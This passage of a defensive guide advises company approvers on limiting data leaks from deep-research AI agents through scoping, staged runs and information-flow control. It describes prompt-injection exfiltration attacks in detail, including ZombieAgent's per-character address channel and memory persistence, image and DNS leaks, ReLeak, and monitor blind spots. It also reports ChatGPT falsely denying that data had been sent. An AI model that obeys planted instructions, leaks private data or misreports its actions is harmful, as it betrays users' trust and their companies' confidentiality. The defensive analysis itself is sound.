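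Even where the Workspace Intelligence switches apply, they only stop Gemini from searching a service on its own. If the Drive switch is off, Gemini will still read a particular file when a user asks about it. A third setting turns off Gemini's features within one service, but Google warns that users can still reach that service's data through Gemini in another app.

Changes to Workspace Intelligence can take up to 48 hours to apply, and changes to a Claude role can take up to 15 minutes. Research could continue during either delay, so an administrator responding to a leak should look for a faster way to cut off access.

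For Microsoft 365 Copilot, PromptArmor lists a switch for each connected source and a staged rollout that limits the source to selected users. It makes sense to start with two or three analysts so the company can look for over-shared files before everyone has access. Microsoft also has a label setting that stops its online content-analysis services from accessing files in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The setting applies only in those apps, so the approver should test whether Researcher can still find a labelled file in SharePoint.

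### Scoping the supplier brief

In the invented supplier brief, the analyst starts with access to a whole mailbox, the document store and the customer database. The approver asks which records the brief needs and reduces each source to those:

| Source | Before | After | Records before | Records after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Whole mailbox | Messages labelled "Norvane" from the last 90 days | 48,000 | 140 |
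| Document store | Every file the analyst can open | The Norvane folder | 62,000 | 85 |
| Customer database | All customers | Customers that use Norvane's temperature loggers, without contact details | 3,500 | 22 |
| **Total** | | | **113,500** | **247** |

The agent can now reach about 0.2% of the records it could reach before. An attacker whose email the agent reads during a run can no longer steal other suppliers' prices or a password from an old message.

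This takes some work to set up, because neither Gmail's scopes nor ChatGPT's settings can limit access to one label and the last 90 days. Telling the agent to search only recent Norvane messages isn't enough, because planted instructions could cause the model to ignore that restriction.

Using a separate account for research is simpler. The company creates a mailbox that receives copies of the Norvane messages and deletes them after 90 days. It gives the same account access to only the Norvane folder, and the analyst connects this account to ChatGPT. As OpenAI explains, ChatGPT can reach only what the connected account can open, so Google enforces the limit even if ChatGPT's own restrictions fail. The analyst must also disconnect the usual work account, or the agent may use it instead.

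Alternatively, the company can build its own MCP server that returns only the permitted records. This is more flexible and suits a customer database that can't hide contact details itself. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells developers to request only the access they need and to check it on every tool call. The server must apply the 90-day limit when it fetches a document as well as when it searches. Otherwise, an agent that already has an old message's identifier could still open the message.

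The risk also depends on how messages are labeled. If a rule labels every email that mentions Norvane, a stranger can get planted instructions into the run by putting the name in the subject line. A rule that accepts only mail from Norvane's own addresses keeps out most strangers, but it still lets Norvane write to the agent, and Norvane has an interest in learning whether the company will renew the contract. Having the analyst label messages by hand is safer, although people may miss hidden text.

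Scoping doesn't reduce the number of flows unless the company removes a tool. The 247 records the agent can still read also contain the most information about Norvane, including recent price negotiations and the memo about ending the contract. Blocking the other 113,253 records therefore does very little to stop someone who wants to know the company's plans for Norvane.

If the brief only summarizes Norvane's deliveries, the approver can move the memo out of the folder. But if the brief has to advise on renewing the contract, the agent needs to know about the planned termination. Once it has read the memo, it can reveal the termination in a web search just as easily as if it had access to the whole document store.

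## Running public and private research separately

A staged run splits the research into separate requests, none of which has both private sources and an outbound channel. An agent that has read the termination memo then can't reveal it in a web search, because it can't search the web. OpenAI's developer guide recommends this for sensitive data. The developer first sends a research request with web search on and the private MCP server off, then a second request with the private server on and web search off. The public findings go into the second request, and nothing from the second request goes back to the web.

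### The supplier brief in two stages

The analyst in the Norvane example has five tools. Three hold private data, and the other two send queries to outsiders, so they belong in different stages:

| | Public stage | Private stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tools switched on | Web search, the rating firm's server | Email, document store, customer database |
| What the agent starts with | A question that contains no private facts | The full question and the notes from the public stage |
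| Who receives the queries | The search provider, website operators, the rating firm | The providers of the three private sources |
| Outward flows | 0 × 2 = 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |

A run with all five tools had 6 outward flows. If the analyst turned off web search in the private stage but forgot the rating firm's server, 3 of those flows would remain, because the agent could still put text from the mailbox, the document store or the database into a query to that firm. The 6 flows among the private sources would not change.

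Memory should be off in both stages because it counts as a private source and could carry a detail from the memo into a later web search.

The question for the public stage also needs careful wording, since anything in it can end up in a search query. If the analyst asks for alternatives to Norvane, the search provider can guess why. Asking for the prices and delivery times of all temperature logger makers, including Norvane, produces much the same material and reveals less.

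The private stage is hard to set up in a chatbot, because the research modes in Claude and ChatGPT may not run without web search. The analyst may have to use an ordinary chat with web search off and ask several questions, instead of having deep research plan the searches. The approver should check that write actions are off too, since ordinary chats can use them. The private stage should be a new chat, and nobody should turn on web search in it later, because the conversation still contains whatever the agent read.

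### What planted instructions can still do

Notes from the public stage may contain instructions that someone planted on a web page. OpenAI tells developers to upload only files they trust, and notes from the open web don't meet that standard.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show how planted instructions can gain authority as they pass from one agent to another. They built a system of three agents, each with its own protection against such instructions. A user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That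 agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the outside address.

An analyst who pastes the public notes into the prompt of the private stage makes the same mistake. Attaching the notes as a separate file is better, though the chatbot still reads both the prompt and the file and may confuse them. In a staged run, however, the agent has no email tool or web search, so it can't send anything even if it obeys the planted text.

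The private stage can still write a misleading report. Suppose Norvane's website has hidden text telling AI agents to describe its deliveries as reliable. The private stage might then play down complaints it finds in the mailbox. The analyst can reduce this risk by asking for the public notes as a table of prices, delivery times and source addresses, since a number or date leaves little room for instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in software, where a model that reads untrusted text may be allowed to return only "yes" or "no". A false price would still get through in the table. For an important decision, the analyst can also run the private stage without the notes and compare the conclusions.

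### How the separation fails

**The stages run in the wrong order.** If the analyst starts with the private sources and gives the resulting summary to a run with web search, the summary becomes a private source. If the rating firm's server is also on, there are 2 outward flows instead of 6, but the summary probably contains the most sensitive facts from all three sources.

For developers who need this order, OpenAI suggests using a second model to check each tool call and block suspicious ones. Its sample prompt includes only a single call, so the monitor would miss a leak that builds up over several harmless-looking queries, as in *MosaicLeaks*. The monitor is also instructed to block only attempts to change the model's behaviour, leak hidden context or steal data, so a sensible search for temperature loggers available before March might well pass.

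**Live links or images in the report can leak data.** The private stage has no web access, but the person who opens the report does. The AgentFlayer attack sent data out in an image's address, and text planted in the public notes could attempt the same. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends treating displayed links as public channels unless the company has approved the host.

The simplest fix is a plain-text report with no images. If readers need links to sources, software can remove any address that doesn't exactly match one in the public notes. The agent wrote those notes before it read the memo, so the addresses in them can't contain text from the memo.

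**A private connector can write to pages that outsiders can read.** In the attack on GitHub's MCP server, the agent posted data from a private repository as a public comment. Some GitHub pages are open to everyone, even if the company thinks of GitHub as one internal system.

Shared pages can leak data even without planted instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who creates a shared page in Notion, a workspace app, and asks an agent's user to fill in a section. The agent has strict instructions to get consent before answering requests for private information, but it treats the page as ordinary teamwork, skips the check, and writes down a third person's mental health details.

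In another test, an outsider asks the agent to clean up a page of true and false records. The agent refuses to delete the true ones, so the outsider learns which records are true. The three new attacks leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items against a defence that relied on instructions to the model. Earlier attacks on the same defence leaked at most 3.0%.

In the supplier brief, the risk is a folder or document that the company shares with Norvane. If write actions are on, a comment there could reveal the termination to Norvane. The analyst should also save the finished report somewhere Norvane can't open.

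### Which questions can be split

Public research can come first only if it doesn't require private facts. *MosaicLeaks* looked for tasks that would tempt agents to leak, starting with *DRBench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks that combine company files with the web. One task asks how Lee's Market, the invented grocery company, can use the food-tracing rules known as FSMA 204 to improve safety and customer trust. An agent can look up the rules without knowing the company's plans, and read the company's files without searching the web. *MosaicLeaks* found that agents could solve the web and company parts of such tasks entirely in parallel.

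How *DRBench* was built explains this. *DRBench* started with a public web page, built a question around it, and only then added invented private facts to help answer the question. For example, the public page might say that grocers need a traceability plan, while an internal file gives the plan's cost.

Of the 1,001 dependent chains in *MosaicLeaks*, 790 mix company and web questions. In 709 of those, a web question comes after a company question, so a run that finishes its web research first can't solve them in the intended way. The other 81 start with web questions and then use only company documents.

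These figures don't show how many real questions can be split, since the creators of each benchmark chose the structure. A company can find out by taking 20 of its recent research requests and asking, for each, whether someone who had never seen its files could have written all the web queries. If so, the request suits a staged run. If not, a broader search may still work:

| Question | What the web search needs | How to run it |
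|---|---|---|
| What has Norvane announced this year? | Only the public name | Public stage alone |
| Are Norvane's prices higher than its competitors'? | The product type | Public stage for competitors' prices, private stage for Norvane's |
| Who could replace Norvane before March? | Apparently the date | Collect delivery times for every maker, then apply the date in the private stage |
| Is the subcontractor named in Norvane's email in financial trouble? | A name that appears only in the email | A person writes the query |

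The analyst can research a replacement for Norvane without using a private fact in the public stage, even though the question seems to need one. This involves gathering more public material than necessary, then selecting from it in the private stage. It takes longer and may bring in irrelevant pages. It also works less well when there are thousands of possible answers, as with the subcontractor.

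### Having a person write the public queries

For questions that can't be split, a person can carry information between the stages:

1. The private stage reads the company's sources and lists what it still needs to know from the web.
2. The analyst decides which of those questions are safe to research and writes the queries.
3. A new public run, with no private sources or memory, researches them.
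4. The analyst gives the results to the private stage.

The analyst should write the queries from scratch instead of pasting in the agent's suggestions. If the agent has read a planted email, a suggested query could contain encoded data that looks like a product code. The analyst also has information the agent may not have, such as that the subcontractor's involvement is secret.

Writing all the queries before sending any lets the analyst check what they reveal together. A search for the subcontractor and another for temperature loggers may each seem harmless, but together they could point to Norvane. If the set reveals too much, the analyst can remove a query or make it broader.

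This method makes deep research much slower, because the agent has to stop whenever a private fact leads to a new public question. It suits a brief with three or four such questions better than one with thirty. Analysts can also make mistakes, and one in a hurry may approve the agent's list without checking it.

### Enforcing the separation in software

A company that builds its own agent can use software to keep public and private research separate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that the system around the model should treat the model as untrusted and enforce the security rules itself.

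One way to do this is information-flow control, which records where data came from and limits where it can go. Each piece of data gets two labels, one for whether the company trusts the source and one for who may read the data. When the agent combines several pieces, the result gets the stricter labels. Before each tool call, a separate program checks the labels against the company's rules.

Microsoft gives an example in which Alex's agent answers two emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. The other is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, its reply has these permitted readers:

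{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The program therefore won't let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own. This works even if the agent has reworded the figures, because the label depends on what the agent read.

The Norvane memo's permitted readers might be the analyst and the head of operations. The search provider isn't among them, so the program would block every web search after the agent read the memo. In effect, the run becomes a private stage as soon as the agent opens a private document.

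*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent send data out if either the recipients may read it or no untrusted content has influenced the decision. That rule stops attackers, but it would allow the accidental Norvane leak if the agent had read only trusted internal documents. To prevent accidents too, a company has to check in every case that the recipients may read the data. For tools that only read but contact the outside world, such as web search, Microsoft suggests allowing a call only when everything in the call is public.

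Blocking every search after the first private document would make many tasks impossible, so newer designs keep some data from the main model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL does this with two models. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the rules before every call. An instruction planted in an email or web page can distort a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

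Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. It hides untrusted results from the planning model at first. The model can open them if it needs to, but it is then blocked from some later actions. PRUDENTIA, the successor by Kolluri and colleagues, also describes the rules to the model so that it can account for them when planning. For systems with several agents, the October 2026 design multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, which prevents the failure in the job applicant example.

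FlowSeal, by Shim and colleagues, checks everything an agent is about to write or share, to protect against people who talk the agent into revealing private data. It isn't designed to stop planted instructions.

### Measured security and lost usefulness

All of these designs stopped most or all of the attacks in their tests:

| Design | Test | Attacks or leaks without it | With it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
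|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, May 2025 | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 152 successful attacks | 0 | Office tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 59.0%, Slack tasks from 93.3% to 47.6% |
| PRUDENTIA, February 2026 | WASP, with four models | 14.6% to 61.1% | 0% | Completion stayed the same or rose |
| FlowSeal, September 2026 | Shared-page requests | 52.2% | 0.5% | 72.4% success, against 75.9% for the best rival defence |
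| CaMeL in each agent, October 2026 | MultiAgentDojo, with five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on a separate test |
| multi-CaMeL, October 2026 | MultiAgentDojo, with five models | 12.9% | 0.0% | A further 3.2 points lower on that test |

PRUDENTIA's WASP result is limited evidence that an agent can be secured without making it less useful, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which didn't require reading any untrusted text. AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel and Slack, is a harder test. There, with OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

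The restrictions reduce task success less for stronger models. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points on average, and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. But these models also gain less protection on the benchmark, because even without CaMeL the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might still be vulnerable to attacks outside the benchmark, since a large public contest produced successful attacks on every leading model tested. For these models, CaMeL's main benefit is therefore protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

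The experiments also left out rules about who may read which data. The 0.0% therefore means that no planted instruction took control of an agent, but it doesn't measure accidental leaks.

Deep research may lose more usefulness than these figures suggest. Most CaMeL failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any results. A deep research agent normally bases each search on the results of the last one, and none of these benchmarks tests this. The agents also sometimes received data for the wrong period and carried on without noticing. A staged run has a similar weakness, since the private stage can't go back to the web to check a doubtful price.

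Microsoft has started to put these ideas into developer products, releasing FIDES in its Agent Framework on 20 May 2026, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). GitHub's MCP server can now label its results, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for enforcing the rules. Developers have to switch on both features. GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as trusted, which is reasonable for code that only employees can change. It would be a mistake to label a mailbox this way, because it also contains emails from strangers.

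Labels also don't prevent some indirect leaks. Suppose the agent plans to search for other suppliers only if it reads in the memo that the contract will end. The search query might contain nothing from the memo, but running it reveals the decision. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent these leaks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a related flaw in CaMeL's interpreter that can leak one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, any number of times. One bit is enough to reveal whether the company will keep Norvane. The October 2026 version of multi-CaMeL still had the flaw. A staged run that does public research first avoids the problem because the agent makes no outside requests after it reads the memo.

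## Limiting where the agent can send data

Some questions can't be split into stages, so the agent has to read private data and search the web in the same run. The remaining option is to limit what its requests can contain and where it can send them. In a hosted chatbot, the vendor builds most of these limits. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around them since 2023, and those bypasses help an approver judge what the current limits stop.

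### Why a list of trusted sites falls short

The simplest limit is a list of sites the agent may contact. A company that only researches a dozen known sites should use one. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why such a list isn't enough for open web research.

A link to a trusted site can redirect to another site, so software that checks only the first address may let a request through to an attacker. A developer can check every address along the way, but a trusted site can also pass data on without a redirect.

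That happened in SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Varonis demonstrated. When the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot searched the victim's data and put what it found into an image address. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Microsoft's security rules allowed requests to Bing's image search, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address. The Next Web reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a catalogue number on 4 June 2026. Microsoft has since fixed it, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

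OpenAI is also concerned that a strict list would warn people so often that they learn to click through without reading, because they visit far more sites than any list can hold. Deep research makes this worse, because a single run can visit 100 sites. If a list covered 95% of them, the user would still get five warnings.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) also describes such lists as impractical for connectors that must draw on many sources. Looking for suspicious addresses doesn't work well either, because ordinary websites often encode data in their addresses, so a filter that flags encoded text raises many false alarms.

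### Opening addresses only as written

Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data without a click. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts what followed. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023, but didn't make clear how it decided that an address was safe. Rehberger found ways around the check, and the macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

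OpenAI added further protections around August 2025, the month it fixed ShadowLeak. In that attack, the agent added an employee's details to the attacker's web address. Radware found that ChatGPT would now open addresses only exactly as given and would not add anything to them, even when told to.

Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, got around this rule by conveying stolen data through which addresses ChatGPT opened, rather than through the text of an address. The planted email contained 37 ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses in order, and the attacker's server recorded which ones it opened. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address. As in ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers, and the user only had to ask for something that involved Gmail.

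Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on 16 December. The 2025 rule had left open a route that researchers had already published. Rehberger described it in 2023, and *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) used a similar method on ChatGPT. That paper predicted that new attacks would keep following fixes for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses.

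### How much a choice of address can reveal

If an attacker provides *N* addresses and the agent opens one of them, the choice of address reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. Over *k* requests, the limit is *k* × log₂ *N* bits. With 37 addresses, the limit is about 5.2 bits per request. The timing of the requests could reveal a little more.

A password of ten random lowercase letters and digits contains 10 × log₂ 36 ≈ 51.7 bits. The number of requests it takes to leak that password depends on how many addresses the attacker has prepared:

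| Addresses available | Most bits per request | Requests to leak the password |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 52 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 4 |

A cap on page visits is a stronger limit than a cap on the number of addresses. Halving the number of requests halves the total data an attacker can receive, while halving the number of addresses removes only one bit per request.

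In 2024, ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited the method in the 2024 paper to ten characters. Deep research would be of little use with that cap. A run that opens 100 pages could leak up to 100 characters through 37 addresses, enough for several passwords.

A developer could instead cap the visits to any one site. Three visits to a site with 1,000 pages can leak at most 30 bits, too few for a whole contract. But a six-digit price contains only about 20 bits, and an attacker can register more than one site.

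Even smaller secrets can leak in a single request. The agent's choice between two pages is enough to reveal whether the company will keep Norvane, and its choice among 12 is enough to reveal the month the contract ends. No practical cap on visits can protect facts this small, so an approver who worries about them has to keep them out of any run with web access.

### How ZombieAgent stayed in memory

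Radware also made the attack last beyond a single chat. OpenAI had tried to separate ChatGPT's memory from its connectors. Once a chat used connectors, it couldn't use memory, and ChatGPT wouldn't open an attacker's addresses if they came from memory. But a chat could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards.

In the demonstration, the user shared a file with planted instructions that made ChatGPT store two rules in its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it every time the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The attacker's addresses were in the email, not in memory, so the ban on opening addresses from memory didn't help.

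From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered the user, even in new chats. To end the attack, someone would have had to find and remove the stored rules, since closing the chat or deleting the file wouldn't have stopped it.

The attack could also spread. Radware had ChatGPT send email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then sent the same planted email to each address. In a company, many of those addresses would belong to colleagues who use the same chatbot.

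Varonis found a similar weakness, which it named CoSnitch, in Microsoft's Copilot. It told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes how a web page that Copilot summarised could plant lasting instructions in its memory, and these remained after a password change. A company that changes an employee's password after a suspected leak should therefore check the assistant's memory too.

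### Checking addresses against a public index

In January 2026, OpenAI described a different test, in which ChatGPT checks whether the exact web address was already public. This is narrower than checking whether the site is trustworthy.

The check works in three steps:

1. A crawler, a program that browses the web for pages, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
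2. Before the agent opens a page or loads an image automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it. If not, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

An address that contains the price the company pays Norvane is very unlikely to be on the public web already, so it should fail the check. The check also makes redirects less of a problem. If a trusted site forwards visitors to whatever destination its address contains, that whole address, including any stolen data, would have to be in the index to pass.

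OpenAI seems to have used part of this idea in its fix for ZombieAgent. A January 2026 news report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, says that ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails, with exceptions such as links in a well-known public index.

OpenAI promises that the check will stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself, but not that the page is accurate or free of planted instructions. An attacker's page can be in the index, and the agent can still read it and follow any instructions on it.

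Embrace The Red calls the check a significant improvement, but an attacker can still use one address per letter if all the addresses are in the index, as OpenAI acknowledges in its paper on the check. A fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and a bigger site could offer thousands. The limit of log₂ *N* bits per request therefore still applies. The attacker only has to prepare the pages well in advance and tell the agent what each one stands for.

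To make this harder, Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that repeat visits don't reach the site, or refuse to open the same address twice in a session. An attacker who uses one page per letter would then not receive the second "n" in "Norvane".

ZombieAgent already avoided repeating addresses. Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. A text of ten letters or digits requires 360 addresses. Rehberger's suggestions would therefore force attackers to use larger sites, but they wouldn't stop the method.

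He also doubts that every team at OpenAI will know about the check and build it into every new feature. His experience with the macOS and iOS apps supports this. An approver can't assume that a new feature has the same protection as the main chat window.

As far as Rehberger knows, ChatGPT also treats any address in the user's message as safe for that chat. An analyst who pastes a whole email into the prompt may therefore approve every link in it, so it's safer to leave the links out.

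The three address rules would have different effects on the requests an agent might make during the supplier brief:

| Request | List of trusted sites | Ban on altered addresses | Index check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an attacker's address with Norvane's prices added | Blocks it, unless a trusted site relays it | Blocks it | Blocks it or warns the user |
| Choosing among ready-made addresses from an email | Blocks it, unless the site is on the list | Allows it | Blocks it or warns the user, unless the addresses are in the index |
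| Searching the web for loggers "before March termination" | Allows it if the search provider is on the list | Allows it | Allows it, since a query isn't a page address |

### Checking what a request contains

None of the address rules helps with the web search in the last row, which is how most accidental leaks would happen. OpenAI's Safe Url is meant to cover such searches by checking them, along with page visits, for information from the conversation. OpenAI also uses Safe Url for page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser.

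OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software limits how much a worker can refund. Safe Url is based on the same reasoning. The model should refuse to leak data, but a separate check should limit the damage when someone tricks it into leaking data.

The index check seems to be part of Safe Url, because OpenAI refers readers to the January post for details of Safe Url. But a search query has no public address to look up, and OpenAI doesn't explain in either post how Safe Url decides that a query contains private information. Like a filter that removes names and dates, Safe Url may catch an exact price but miss a paraphrase such as "loggers available by the end of winter".

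Safe Url can't block everything that comes from a private source either, because OpenAI lets ChatGPT use relevant information from apps in its web searches. The March post gives no figures for how many leaks Safe Url catches or how often it blocks harmless queries. Until OpenAI publishes some, an approver shouldn't rely on Safe Url to catch a query like the one about Norvane.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest setting, removes most of the ways the agent can send requests, rather than checking each one. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June.

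OpenAI listed these limits in early December 2026:

- **Web browsing** uses only cached content, which means copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. Results may be out of date or missing.
- **Deep research and agent mode** are off.
- **Images** from the web don't load, and ChatGPT may not show images in its ordinary answers.
- **File downloads** are off, although users can still upload their own files.
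- **Code written in Canvas**, ChatGPT's editor for documents and programs, can't use the network.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that when ChatGPT browses in Lockdown Mode, no live request leaves OpenAI's controlled network. If that also applies to search queries, it would prevent the accidental Norvane leak as well as most attacks.

The setting doesn't affect memory, conversation sharing or how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accesses the network. Instructions planted in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and could make its answer wrong.

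Lockdown Mode's effect on connected apps depends on the account. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, such as Enterprise workspaces, apps and MCP servers don't turn off automatically, and administrators decide which ones members can use. If the rating firm's server from the supplier brief were still on, it could keep receiving queries. An approver who hears that a team "uses Lockdown Mode" should ask for the list of enabled apps.

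Administrators in managed workspaces turn the mode on by creating a special role and assigning people to it. This role takes priority, so a second role with looser permissions can't restore what it restricts. The restrictions are therefore harder to weaken by accident than those in Claude's custom roles, where the more permissive setting applies when roles conflict.

Check Point Research found a way around Lockdown Mode. When ChatGPT previews a web page it has written, it keeps the preview in a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the application. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that pop-up windows could escape the sandbox. The victim had to chat with a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else had configured.

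In ChatGPT Classic, the old desktop app, the attack worked without the victim clicking anything, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. The victim's messages went to the attacker's server without any sign on the screen. OpenAI will shut down that app on 30 January 2027.

Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed the permissions behind the flaw. Check Point retested the method and found that it no longer worked. The company's research doesn't document any mass theft of conversations. The flaw was in the software that displays ChatGPT's answers, so turning off web tools didn't protect against it.

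### What it means that deep research is off

OpenAI says it disables some features entirely when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees that data is safe. A deterministic guarantee holds whatever the model does. Deep research is off in Lockdown Mode, so OpenAI evidently can't yet give such a guarantee for an agent that plans its own searches on the live web.

Willison (2026) thinks the mode looks very good because it removes the outbound channel instead of trying to detect attacks. Willison also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, describes the mode as a worthwhile trade-off for people at higher risk and says it isn't meant for everyone.

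OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, and gives executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of people who might. An approver can fairly apply the same thinking to data and conclude that material sensitive enough to justify Lockdown Mode shouldn't be in a deep research run with web access.

Lockdown Mode can still be useful for the private stage of a staged run, because that stage needs neither live browsing nor images. In a managed workspace, an administrator could give the analyst a Lockdown Mode role with read access to the mailbox, the document store and the customer database. The analyst couldn't then run deep research for the public stage until a workspace owner removed the role, so it may be easier to have a colleague without that role do it.

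On a self-serve Business account, the analyst can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat and do the public research there. The private stage then can't access the mailbox live, so the analyst has to upload the relevant emails and files. This takes longer, but it limits the agent to documents the analyst has chosen. The weakness is that users who have this option could turn the mode off in the wrong chat.

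### Leaks through the provider's own services

The address checks, Safe Url and Lockdown Mode all deal with routes that OpenAI knew about when it designed them. In 2026, researchers repeatedly found other routes, inside services that the chatbot provider runs for its own purposes:

| Product | What carried the data | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Lookups of domain names | 20 February 2026 |
| ChatGPT | An internal store of software packages | Before 8 September 2026 |
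| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Code that Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Background processing of new documents | 11 November 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Bing, when it fetched an image | 15 November 2026 |

Check Point Research found both of the ChatGPT flaws in the table. The first was the hidden route out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Programs there couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they could still look up domain names. A lookup passes through outside servers, so a program could send data to whoever runs a domain by putting the data in a made-up name under that domain and looking it up.

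According to Check Point Research, ChatGPT gave no warning because the model treated its environment as unable to send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a data transfer. In one test, a user uploaded medical results to a custom GPT that posed as a doctor, and the patient's name and the GPT's assessment went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently said no. An employee who suspects a leak therefore can't confirm or rule it out by asking the chatbot.

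OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem when Check Point reported it.

In the second flaw, data could reach the attacker without leaving OpenAI's systems. ChatGPT runs each account's code in a separate container, a closed environment with no internet access, but the containers could all reach the same internal store of software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that code in one account could attach notes to items in this store and code in another could read them, so the attacker only needed a ChatGPT account.

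Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT read a victim's Gmail and passed the data to the attacker's chat while it answered an ordinary question. The victim first had to use a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. The only sign was a small label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail.

OpenAI shut down the internal store. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* notes that the route was already closed when Check Point finished its report. Checking web addresses or search queries couldn't have stopped this leak, because the attack used neither.

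The three Copilot flaws are together called ReLeak. Simonovich (2026) published them in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026 for Cato Networks, a security company. The same research team had earlier found EchoLeak, in which an attacker's email could make Copilot give away company data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by the time the researchers disclosed it in June 2025.

ReLeak also started with an email that the victim didn't need to open. Copilot read it while handling a normal request, and Microsoft's protections against planted instructions failed to stop the attack. The researchers then had three separate ways to get the data out, described by Infosecurity Magazine (2026):

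- **An image:** Copilot put confidential data in an image's address, and Bing fetched that address from the attacker's server.
- **A document:** Copilot created a file with a link that contained the data, and Microsoft's own background software opened the link. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- **Code:** Copilot ran a program that sent the data straight to an outside server, even though Microsoft had meant to isolate the environment from the network.

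The image route resembles SearchLeak, where Bing also fetched an attacker's address. Microsoft seems to have fixed the path SearchLeak used without stopping Bing from passing on data for Copilot in general. The code route resembles the first ChatGPT flaw because in both cases the provider stated in its documentation that programs couldn't send data out.

The document route is unusual because the data could leave after the chat had ended. The file went to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's software processed it. A user who became suspicious and stopped Copilot might have wrongly thought they had prevented a leak.

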